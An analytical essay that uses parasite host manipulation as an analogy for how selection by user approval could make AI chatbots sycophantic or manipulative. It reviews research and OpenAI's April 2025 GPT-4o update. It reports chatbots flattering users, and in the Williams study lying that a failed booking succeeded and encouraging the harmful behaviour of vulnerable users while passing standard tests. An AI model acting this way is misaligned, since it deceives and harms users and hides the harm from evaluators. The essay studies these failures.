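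The equations are therefore useful for reasoning about which factors matter, but there is little reason so far to trust them to predict how strongly a given parasite will manipulate its host. There is even less reason to trust predictions about AI that are based on them.

### Translating the equations to AI

Each term has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Term | For a parasite | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
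| W | Fitness | How much the model propagates |
| p₀ | Passive transmission | Passive adoption |
| b | Extra transmission per unit of effort | Extra adoption per unit of usefulness or reputation given up |
| N | Parasites in one host | Models that one person uses |
| r | Relatedness of those parasites | How far those models share a lineage |
| x | Share of reproduction given up | Share of usefulness or reputation given up |

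The predictions below are inferences from this translation, not findings about AI.

**Strong demand weakens the incentive to manipulate.** Suppose flattery would win a chatbot three more users per hundred people, but would make it worse at its job and cut each user's value to its developer by a tenth. Measured in full-value users per hundred people, flattery would raise the total from 5 to 7.2 (8 × 0.9) for a chatbot that would otherwise have five users, but lower it from 60 to 56.7 (63 × 0.9) for one that would otherwise have sixty.

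The relevant demand is for a particular model. Nearly everyone might want an AI assistant, but if ten assistants are equally good, each would attract only a small share of users without manipulation. Many models could therefore gain from flattery even when overall demand is high. The prediction is more reassuring about a model that does something its rivals cannot.

**Rivals can free ride on a chatbot's manipulation unless it promotes only its own lineage.** If a chatbot leaves people with too much trust in AI of every kind, its rivals gain users without giving up any of their own usefulness. When a person uses four unrelated models and p₀/b is 0.2, the stable effort is only 0.16. If the chatbot's influence instead makes people loyal to it alone, rivals get no benefit and the stable effort is 0.40, as for a lone parasite. Selection should therefore favour chatbots that build attachment to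 themselves over those that build enthusiasm for AI in general.

The Price equation gives the same answer. If one model's influence helps all models equally, average growth rises, but that model doesn't grow any faster than the rest. Exerting the influence also slows the model's own growth, so it grows more slowly than the others and selection works against the trait.

Free riding matters less if one company supplies most of the models that a person uses. Models from the same lineage might run the assistant on someone's phone, the writing tool at their office and the customer service chatbot at their bank. These models resemble the four clones, for which manipulation can be worthwhile even when passive adoption is high. Partial relatedness also reduces free riding, for example when a developer distils a rival's model. If four models were half related (r = 0.5), the stable effort at p₀/b =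 0.2 would be about 0.35, more than twice the figure for unrelated models.

**Models that face early retirement gain more from manipulation.** This follows from Poulin's prediction about life span, a factor the formula above leaves out. A model that its developer will replace in six months lacks the time that a longer-lived model has to gain users through its merits. But retirement is a loss to the lineage only if the successor comes from elsewhere or has a different character. If the developer builds the next version from the old one with the same recipe, the traits carry on, so there is less to gain from keeping the old version in service.

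**Manipulation should be strongest when a user's decision matters most.** Parasitic worms have a larger effect on their hosts when the right predator is present. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalents are the moments when someone rates an answer, renews a subscription or tries to leave. Selection could produce this pattern only if training or product tests reward what the model does at those moments.

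### Where the comparison breaks down

When a bird eats a cockle, every fluke in the cockle's foot reaches the bird, whether or not it helped get the cockle eaten. But a person who uses four chatbots can cancel three and keep one, so the term bNx̄, which gives every parasite the same benefit, describes only the part of a model's influence that makes people use AI more in general. The size of that part is an empirical question.

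Rivals can also undo each other's influence. The formula leaves this out because it treats all the parasites as having the same interest. *Conflicts over host manipulation between different parasites and pathogens* (Hafer, 2016) reviews cases in which their interests conflict. Gammarids that carry a worm that must next infect a bird swim higher in the water, where birds can catch them. Some also carry a second parasite, which passes from mother to offspring and dies if a bird eats the host. Gammarids with both parasites stay at about the same depth as those with only the second, as if the worm had no effect. Similarly, if one chatbot praises a user's business plan, the user may get a more critical opinion from a second chatbot and trust the first one less. This protection would fail if both chatbots flattered the user.

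The formula also describes where selection ends up after many generations under stable conditions. Chatbots have had few generations, and their developers deliberately change them between generations. A lineage could be far more or far less sycophantic than the formula predicts just because its developer recently changed the training recipe.

The most serious problem is that the argument for moderation depends on manipulators losing or risking something valuable. The cockle fluke runs a risk from the fish, and the fluke in the ant's brain dies. A language model needs no more computation to produce a flattering sentence than a frank one. Flattery may still damage a chatbot's reputation, but only if users notice that the advice was bad and blame the chatbot for it.

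b is very large when flattery brings a lot of extra adoption for a tiny loss of usefulness or reputation. The ratio p₀/b then falls towards zero, and strong demand no longer offers much protection. If flattery causes no such loss, no trade-off limits it, and selection favours any amount that wins even a few more users. The prediction about strong demand is therefore most believable for work in which users soon discover mistakes, such as programming, and least believable for personal advice, where they may never find out.

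Training on users' approval can make a model more sycophantic even if sycophancy gives it no advantage in the market. This can happen whether passive adoption is high or low, and even if the flattery later drives customers away. The parasite equations have no term for this effect because parasites aren't trained on their hosts' reactions.

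## Testing whether a behaviour raises use at the user's expense

The equations above assume that we can recognise manipulation when we see it. With a chatbot this is hard, because people may return to one that misleads them, to one that helps them, or to one that does some of each. Four questions separate these cases:

1. Does the behaviour raise propagation?
2. Does it raise propagation by more than the model's usefulness explains?
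3. Does the user lose by it?
4. Did selection favour the behaviour because it raises propagation? If not, it is a side effect.

A behaviour that passes all four tests is the AI counterpart of host manipulation. One that passes only the first three is a side effect of some cause other than selection, but it still harms people and its developer should still remove it. If selection produced the behaviour, removing it from one model may not last, because the same pressure will tend to bring it back in later models. A side effect may disappear when its cause does.

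### Comparing three versions of a chatbot

An experiment could answer the questions about propagation, usefulness and loss. Suppose a company randomly assigns 10,000 new users to each of three versions of a chatbot. A flattering version praises people and agrees with them. A blunt version corrects their mistakes coldly. A tactful version is as warm as the flattering one but corrects mistakes as often as the blunt one.

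After a month, 4,600 people still use the flattering version, 4,500 the tactful one and 4,200 the blunt one. Compared with the blunt version, the flattering version has kept 400 more users, but the tactful version has kept 300 more without misleading anybody. Agreeing with people when they are wrong therefore accounts for only about 100 of the extra users. A company that tested only the flattering and blunt versions would overestimate that effect fourfold.

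Random assignment matters because people who choose a flattering chatbot may differ from those who don't. If lonely people both prefer flattery and use chatbots more, the flattering version would seem to retain users better even if flattery had no effect on anyone's use.

To find out whether the behaviour leaves users worse off, the company needs a measure that doesn't depend on their opinion of the chatbot. For example, if many users had asked for advice on business plans, the company could check a year later how many of them had lost their savings.

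This experiment would not show whether selection produced the behaviour. Two chatbots could flatter people in the same way and gain the same number of users by it. One might flatter people because its developer kept whichever version people returned to most, and the other because it had learned from a lot of polite text.

### Poulin's conditions for an adaptation

Biologists face the same difficulty with parasites. In 1995, Robert Poulin objected that researchers were often calling changes in host behaviour adaptive on intuition alone. He proposed stricter conditions. The change should be complex and fit its supposed function closely, and researchers must show that it increases the fitness of the parasite or the host. The case is stronger if similar changes have arisen independently in several lineages.

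Poulin mentioned the host because some changes in its behaviour are defences against the parasite. *Behavioral Immunity in Insects* (de Roode and Lefèvre, 2012) describes leaf-cutter ants that switch from daytime to night-time foraging when a parasitic fly is active during the day. The fly causes the change, but the ants benefit. Similarly, someone who has caught a chatbot making mistakes may spend longer on it to check each answer twice, so its errors raise its use in a way that protects the user.

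Few of the published examples Poulin surveyed met more than two of the conditions. Most were simple increases or decreases in something the host already did, and for most, researchers had not shown a benefit to either the parasite or the host.

Sycophancy also scores poorly on complexity, because agreeing with people is a simple way to please them and an accident of training could easily produce it. A chatbot that flattered people mainly in the week before their subscriptions ran out would be much harder to explain as an accident.

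Finding the same behaviour in several lineages is also weaker evidence of a benefit in AI than in biology. If worms from seven distant lineages all made their hosts reckless, biologists would suspect that the hosts' recklessness benefits the worms. But AI developers copy one another, so seven sycophantic models may have got their sycophancy from one source.

### Bold sticklebacks and hungry sticklebacks

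Side effects can be hard to rule out, even in an animal that researchers can infect, starve and dissect. Three-spined sticklebacks, the second host of the tapeworm *S. solidus*, take more risks around predators when infected. The worm may have evolved a way to make them bold, or it may just use so much of their energy that they become hungry enough to take risks.

Hafer and Milinski (2015), in *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites*, looked for a situation where the two explanations predict different behaviour. A worm that is too young to infect a bird dies if a bird eats its fish. If worms have evolved control over the fish's boldness, a young worm should make its host more cautious, or at least no bolder. If hunger is the cause, a young worm should make the fish bolder, because it also needs food.

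The researchers gave some sticklebacks one worm, some two worms 31 days apart, and some none, and analysed the behaviour of 110 fish. Each fish went into a tank with food and a model heron. Once the fish had eaten two bloodworms, the heron's head dipped into the water. They then measured how soon the fish fed again and how much it ate in the next five minutes. They ran four trials with each fish, ten days apart.

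Fish with an older and a younger worm took more risks than fish with an older worm alone. They ate more in the first two trials and went back to feeding sooner in the fourth. The younger worm was therefore adding to a danger that would probably kill it, which an evolved manipulation should not do.

Hafer and Milinski concluded that the drain on the fish's energy was enough to explain its behaviour. They considered whether the two worms could have been cooperating, since the younger one might have been ready for a bird earlier than they assumed. But nearly all the younger worms in the first three trials weighed less than 25 milligrams, and in earlier work no worm that small had established itself in a bird.

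Hafer and Milinski's other experiment was more direct but less convincing. They fed some fish until full and starved others for three days. If worms control their hosts, infected fish should be bold even when full. The well-fed infected fish were no bolder than the well-fed uninfected ones, as the hunger explanation predicts. But the same was true of the starved fish, so the experiment failed to reproduce the behaviour they wanted to explain. They suggest that these fish coped better with a worm because they were older and larger than those in the first experiment. Whatever the reason, the case for a side effect rests mainly on the fish with two worms.

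Svensson, Eghbal and colleagues (2022), in *How cunning is the puppet-master?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested 50 sticklebacks caught in the Baltic Sea off Kalmar, Sweden. Half had just been fed and half had not been fed for a day. Infected fish left their shelter sooner to attack prey under a bright light, and they explored a small maze faster. Feeding made no difference to either behaviour. Svensson and colleagues think it unlikely that hunger alone makes infected fish bold, and they favour the explanation that the worm actively manipulates the fish.

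There are several reasons for caution. The researchers could not tell which fish were infected until they dissected them, and only seven of the 50 had no worms. A day without food may also have been too short to make the uninfected fish bold. Hafer and Milinski point out that a large worm can squeeze the fish's gut so much that the fish never gets full, so some of the "fed" fish may still have been hungry. The worms from Kalmar were large, weighing about half a gram on average, roughly ten times the weight at which they can infect a bird.

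The boldness of infected sticklebacks may be a side effect or an adaptation, and the evidence doesn't yet settle which. Field studies haven't shown that birds catch infected sticklebacks more often, as Svensson and colleagues acknowledge, so even the apparent benefit to the worm is partly an assumption.

### Imprecise manipulation

A parasite that has evolved to manipulate its host might be expected to change the host's behaviour only where this benefits the parasite. Svensson and colleagues tested this in sticklebacks infected with a parasitic worm, using the smell of perch, which eat sticklebacks but cannot host the worm. Infected fish raised their defensive spines less than uninfected fish did, both in plain water and in water that smelled of perch, whereas a perfectly targeted manipulation would have left their fear of perch intact.

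Svensson and colleagues do not take this as proof of a side effect. A worm might do well enough by making its host generally fearless if the host also spends its time in shallow water, where birds hunt and large fish rarely do. Selection can favour a crude method that works often enough, and precise control might be hard to evolve or take too much of the worm's energy.

A behaviour that appears where it doesn't raise use may still have been selected because it raises use elsewhere. Suppose the same model runs a companion app and a tool that helps people fill in a single tax form. Flattery may bring people back to the companion app, but hardly anyone would return to the tax tool because of it. If the model flatters people in both, selection could still have produced the flattery, because a habit that the developer rewarded in one setting can carry over to another.

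Better evidence would come from changing what the developer selects for. A researcher could train two copies of one model the same way, but reward only one of them when people return. If that copy became more sycophantic and the other did not, selection for return visits would be the most likely cause.

It also helps to separate how a behaviour works from why it became common. Paper wasp workers infected with *Xenos vesparum*, a parasitic insect, abandon their nests and gather in groups, where the parasites mate. In *Zombies without puppeteers*, Starks (2026) argues that before describing these wasps as zombies under the parasite's control, as popular accounts do, researchers should consider whether infection merely triggers something wasps already do. Some healthy females also leave their nests and gather before winter.

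In a pilot experiment, Starks's laboratory put a two-millimetre piece of sterile nylon into the abdomens of 13 worker wasps and only handled another 13. Six of the wasps with an implant deserted their nests, compared with one of the others. Nylon can't send chemical signals to a wasp's brain, so at least this part of the behaviour doesn't require a living parasite. The numbers are small, and Starks presents the results as grounds for further experiments, not as proof. The wasps might have deserted just because the implant made them ill.

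A chatbot that flatters people also relies on an existing response, because people liked praise long before there were chatbots. That doesn't make its flattery a side effect in the sense used here, because selection can favour a trait that works by triggering an older response. For example, it can favour the parasites that best trigger a response their hosts already had.

Starks suggests that manipulation may begin this way, as a lucky accident that selection later refines. Hafer and Milinski likewise note that selection can act on a side effect once it affects transmission. Whether selection favours a behaviour in AI can therefore change over time. A model may first become flattering because it imitates polite writing. If its developer then keeps the model because people return to it more, selection has begun to favour the flattery.

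### Where mutual benefit ends

Whether users lose depends on what we compare their situation with. The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks discuss this problem for smartphones in *The six-legged smart phone*, an Open Forum summary of their article in the Australasian Journal of Philosophy. They contrast parasitism with mutualism, in which both sides benefit, as people and their gut bacteria do.

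Brown and Brooks argue that smartphones began as mutualists, because they helped people find their way and stay in touch. The relationship became parasitic, at least some of the time, as popular apps came to serve their makers and advertisers better than their users. The harms to users are lost sleep, weaker offline friendships and mood disorders. Brown and Brooks accept that phones remain useful, for instance to people managing diabetes.

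Something this useful could still be a parasite, as Brown and Brooks's example of the cleaner wrasse helps to show. The wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites and dead skin off larger fish, and both sides gain. Sometimes it cheats and nips the larger fish. The nip is a loss to the larger fish, even though that fish may still be better off than it would be with no cleaner.

With chatbots, we can likewise ask about a single behaviour rather than the whole product. Suppose a chatbot saves someone ten hours of work a month, but its flattery leads them into mistakes that take two hours to fix. They gain eight hours compared with having no chatbot, but lose two compared with using the same chatbot without the flattery. The second comparison is the relevant one for manipulation because it isolates the effect of the flattery. A chatbot can therefore have a behaviour that harms its users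 and still be good for them overall, so calling it a parasite would be misleading.

Brown and Brooks add that people can't easily detect exploitation by their phones, since companies don't advertise how they keep people scrolling. If the same is true of chatbots, users will underreport what they lose.

### What happened when people talked to a sycophantic chatbot

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested parts of the first three questions on people. It first measured how often 11 language models from seven developers endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did.

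The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature, the models endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time. The 11 models included GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, which developers have since replaced, so the figures may not hold for current models.

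Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to find out how such answers affect people. They registered their analysis plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. Each person read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that it was wrong. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed people about as often as leading commercial models do.

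The table gives the differences between people who got sycophantic replies and people who got critical ones. The researchers used scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varying the tone | Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
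| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who got sycophantic replies also trusted the source more. In the live chat, their trust in its competence and in its integrity each rose by a little under half a point.

**Propagation.** The rise in willingness to return is evidence that sycophancy could increase use. But Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do after a single conversation. People who say they would come back may not, and those who do may tire of a chatbot that always agrees with them. Users may also act on its advice, find out that it was bad and leave.

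The endorsement in the replies made participants more willing to return. Differences in price, reputation or habit can't explain this, because participants did not choose which replies they got. A friendlier tone can't explain it either. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the tone had no clear effect on willingness to return.

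People rated the sycophantic answers as more useful, so testing whether those answers were actually worse for them requires a measure of usefulness that doesn't depend on the user. The imagined conflicts had one, because the forum had judged the behaviour wrong and the sycophantic reply said it was fine. By that standard, the worse answer made people more willing to return. In the live chat, nobody had judged who was right, and some participants may have deserved the support they got.

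A more serious gap is that Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval, not with a neutral reply, because people tended to interpret replies that were meant to be neutral as mild approval. Suppose average willingness to return is 5.3 after endorsement and 4.7 after disapproval. If a tactful, noncommittal reply would have scored 4.7, endorsement makes people more willing to return. If it would have scored 5.3, endorsement has no effect and disapproval makes people less willing to return. In either case, a sycophantic chatbot would have an advantage over a critical one, but it would have an advantage over a tactful one only in the first case.

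**Loss to the user.** Participants who got endorsing replies became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person in the conflict, 50 per cent of those who got endorsing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who got critical ones. This looks like a loss of judgement in the imagined conflicts, where the forum had found them at fault. It is less certain in the real conflicts, since some people are better off not repairing a relationship. The effects were smaller in the live chat, perhaps because people know more about their own conflicts than a chatbot does and are harder to sway.

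Participants often failed to notice the sycophancy, and many described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the stated source, people trusted a reply less when they were told that an AI, rather than a human, had written it, but its endorsement swayed them just as much. Brown and Brooks's worry about hidden exploitation therefore seems to apply here, and users' ratings are a poor guide to whether a chatbot has served them well.

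Cheng and colleagues did not test why commercial models are sycophantic. They made the chatbot in their live experiment sycophantic themselves, so its effect on people doesn't show why other models behave that way. They argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy if users prefer it, and that training for immediate satisfaction has probably made it worse. Both hypotheses are reasonable, but they need separate evidence about how developers train and choose models.

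In a letter to Science in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals", according to an excerpt on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026). Whether sycophancy is a by-product depends on what the developer rewards. Training on users' approval can select agreement because people approve of it. Selection can also favour agreement because it brings people back, but only if the developer looks at return visits when choosing what to train or release.

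The exchange also concerned how much agreement is too much. In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human standard is ideal, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant. People might expect a friend to take sides, while an editor asked to polish an angry letter might not comment on the quarrel at all. The lack of a single standard makes the 49 per cent figure a weaker measure of excess agreement. It matters less for the three experiments, which compared one kind of reply with another and did not rely on how often humans agree.

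### From returning to deploying

Even a confirmed rise in return visits would be only one step towards wider deployment. Keeping more users can enlarge a model's user base even if the number of new users stays the same. Suppose a chatbot gains 1,000 new users every month and keeps 80 per cent of its existing users from one month to the next. Its user base will level off at 5,000, where the 1,000 people leaving each month equal the 1,000 arriving. If flattery raises the share who stay to 82 per cent, the user base will level off at about 5,560, 11 per cent more.

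That calculation needs actual rates of staying and leaving, which ratings on a seven-point scale can't provide. It also leaves out everyone else who decides how widely a model spreads. A person who returns to a free chatbot to discuss a quarrel with their sister uses the company's computing power and may never pay for it. A manager who buys an assistant for 10,000 employees may never ask it for personal advice. For sycophancy to get more of a model deployed, the extra visits must lead someone to pay for more copies, recommend the model to others, or build the next version from it.

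The table below sets the evidence against the four tests. For parasites, "usefulness" becomes ordinary exploitation, and the loss falls on the host.

| Evidence | Raises propagation? | Beyond usefulness or ordinary exploitation? | User or host loses? | Selected for that effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hafer and Milinski: sticklebacks with two worms | Plausible, since the fish take more risks | No, energy drain explains it | Yes, through energy loss and greater risk | Probably not |
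| Svensson and colleagues: wild sticklebacks | Plausible, but not shown in the field | Probably, if the fed fish were really full | Probably, through greater risk | They think so, but hunger remains possible |
| Starks: wasps with nylon implants | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested, though a living parasite was unnecessary |
| Brown and Brooks: smartphones | Argued, through greater use | Argued for addictive features | Argued, through lost sleep and attention | Argued, through companies' design choices |
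| Cheng and colleagues: sycophantic replies | Partly, through willingness to return | Partly, but with no neutral reply for comparison | Partly, through poorer judgement in imagined conflicts | Not tested |

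## Whether selecting models by user approval makes them more manipulative

Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies can make people more willing to use a chatbot again, but their experiments did not show why commercial chatbots are sycophantic. Users' approval could cause this sycophancy in two ways.

A developer can train a model on user approval with gradient training, which adjusts the model's weights slightly at each step to make answers that scored well more likely. After many thousands of steps, a kind of answer that was once rare can become common.

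A developer can also compare finished versions in an A/B test and keep the one that people like best or return to most. The developer can only choose among versions it has already built, but the test can run for weeks. It can therefore detect effects that a score for a single answer misses, such as whether flattery brings someone back days later.

Neither gradient training nor product testing requires a model that aims to spread. Training moves the weights towards whatever behavior scored well, and after a product test, developers stop using the losing versions.

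### How an outer loop can change what a system learns

Choosing among versions of a system can bring out behaviour that training alone would not produce. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this with very simple learning programs in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their motivating example was a news recommender scored by how well it predicts clicks. The system can raise its score by learning what its readers like, but also by making their tastes more predictable or driving away readers whose clicks it predicts badly.

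"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. The paper calls the incentive to cause such a change "hidden" if the change would raise the algorithm's score but the algorithm doesn't learn to cause it.

In one test, a program plays a game against its past self, choosing in each round to cooperate or defect. Cooperating takes half a point off its score in the current round and adds a full point in the next. A program that always defects averages −0.5 per round, so one that always cooperates averages 0. But the researchers trained the program only on its score in the current round, where defecting is always better. It learned to defect, as they intended.

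They then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many programs learn side by side, and at regular intervals the procedure overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of programs from the best-scoring fifth. With this addition, the programs often ended up cooperating, especially when the population was large. Each program still learned only from the current round, but those that often happened to cooperate had better scores when the procedure compared them, so it copied them.

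Some programs cooperated even when the procedure compared them after every round, so the outer loop's longer time horizon doesn't seem to be the only reason this works. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a program that is cooperating now was probably also cooperating a round ago, so it is already benefiting when the comparison comes.

Cooperation is harmless in this game, but the same arrangement could favour a chatbot that influences its users. Suppose a company trains chatbots on ratings of single answers, then keeps the version with the best ratings after three months of use. A version that has made its users less critical will do well in that comparison, even though no single rating rewarded it for doing so.

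The researchers also simulated a news service, where the outer loop made recommenders accurate sooner but also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. This is weaker evidence, because they built the simulation so that recommendations would change readers. As a remedy, they kept moving each program to a different environment so that it could not benefit from what it had done earlier. This mostly worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

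### What people's preferences reward

The effect of selecting language models by user approval depends largely on whether people prefer sycophantic answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

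To see whether human feedback could be responsible, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

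"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. On 266 common misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95 per cent of the time. This comparison favoured the sycophantic answer, which was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the plain correction gave no reasons. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer. Even on the hardest misconceptions, the sycophantic answer scored higher only 45 per cent of the time.

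Optimizing for this reward model's scores had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy, such as repeating a user's mistakes, increased during Claude 2's training. But repeating mistakes became less common when the researchers kept the weights fixed and picked the highest-scoring of several answers. The model was also sycophantic before this stage of training began, so human feedback cannot be the only cause.

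Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, help to explain the mixed results. They analysed an idealised form of training and proved that, for any one prompt,

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Here A is 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise, r is the reward, and β is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the answers the model would have given before training. The formula has the same form as the selection term in the Price equation, with possible answers in place of lineages and e^(βr) in place of the growth factor.

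Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user in 30 per cent of its answers, and the reward gives agreeing answers 1.5 times the weight of correcting ones. After training, it agrees in 0.45/1.15, or about 39 per cent, of its answers. Doubling β squares the ratio to 2.25, and agreement rises to about 49 per cent. If correcting answers had the larger weight, the same training would make agreement rarer. A model that never agreed with mistaken users would still never do so after training, because this kind of training can only change how often a model gives answers it already gives.

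Shapira and colleagues then tested whether real reward models score sycophantic answers higher. For each question in which a user stated a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

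More recent work gives further reason to doubt that people reward flattery in general. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, analyzed three sets of human preferences and took into account whether the user was right. The preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. This gap was often largest where the user was right, and agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy.

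The exceptions are more worrying. In one of the three sets, from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on two models' answers, the difference in favour of agreement was 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships. For the same kind of claim, it was −2.3 points in a set with raters from five countries, designed to study differences in values.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions will reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they hold any mistaken belief the question expresses. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, although the data sets also differ in other ways. If the conjecture is right, training on users' thumbs-up ratings is riskier than training on paid raters' judgements.

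Replacing people with an automated judge does not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using another language model as the judge. When the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, the trained model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

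### Training a chatbot to please simulated users

Another difference between users and paid raters is that the chatbot often has information about the user who will rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how training affects a chatbot's use of that information. They trained small language models that had already had safety training, mainly Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users.

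In one setting, the chatbot tried to book something such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. The users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through.

In another experiment, users told the chatbot about problems such as drug use and rated it well if it encouraged them. The researchers doubted that most real people would do this, so they made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful influence could win their approval. Even when just 2 per cent were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify the gameable users from background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The researchers found the same effect when the descriptions did not mention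 gullibility.

One group rated encouragement well and the other rated it badly, so training made it more common in answers to the first group and rarer in answers to the second. This doesn't require a plan to find vulnerable people. In the formula above, the covariance is positive for prompts from the first group and negative for prompts from the second.

Such narrow targeting is hard to detect. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data improved these scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data.

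Using another model to identify and remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. This is a small example of the danger that training on filtered data will favour harmful behaviour the filter misses.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users and designed the users' feedback to be exploitable. Their results therefore show what training can do with exploitable feedback, but not how much of it real users give. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the training could not reward a chatbot for making someone dependent on it over months.

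### Choosing replies and versions by whether people stay

Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, has tested selection for engagement on real users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe training a reward model on signs that a reply had kept someone interested, such as whether the person wrote back. The chatbot, whose weights stayed the same, then drafted several replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted engagement.

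The company tested each reward model on live users and compared their conversation lengths with those of users who had the plain chatbot. Only systems that beat the previous best went on to a second test, in which the company followed two groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. The approach made conversations up to 70 per cent longer and increased retention by more than 30 per cent. Like the game with population-based training, it had two loops. The inner loop chose replies by their immediate effect, and the outer loop kept whichever system did best over a longer period.

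These figures show how strongly the choice of replies can affect use, but not that manipulation caused the increase. Irvine and colleagues did not measure flattery, accuracy or harm to users. The underlying chatbot, GPT-J, was weak by later standards, so many people may have stayed simply because the replies were more entertaining. The researchers mention that training a chatbot on ordinary dialogue had made it dull, and that training it on novels worked better.

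### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used both kinds of selection in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It published an account of the update on 2 May. In November, the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

During training, OpenAI added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

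Engineers made many versions of the update, picked the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tried those on a small share of users. The winner was a version staff called HH. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure inside the company.

The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated people in exaggerated language. OpenAI wrote that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for it, although its rival Anthropic had developed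 one in 2022.

OpenAI began releasing HH on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained about the flattery right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday 27 April, to reduce the flattery quickly, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. Teams that investigated concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

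With HH, the problem appeared outside simulations, in a product that OpenAI said 500 million people used each week. Training on ratings probably made the model more sycophantic, and the product test then favoured the sycophantic version. This goes further than the experiments by Cheng and colleagues because people actually came back more, and the company released the version they came back to.

Users may have returned to HH for reasons other than flattery, since it also differed from earlier versions in other ways. Better memory alone, for example, might make people use a chatbot more often. Comparing HH with a version that had the same abilities but flattered users less would have shown whether flattery brought them back.

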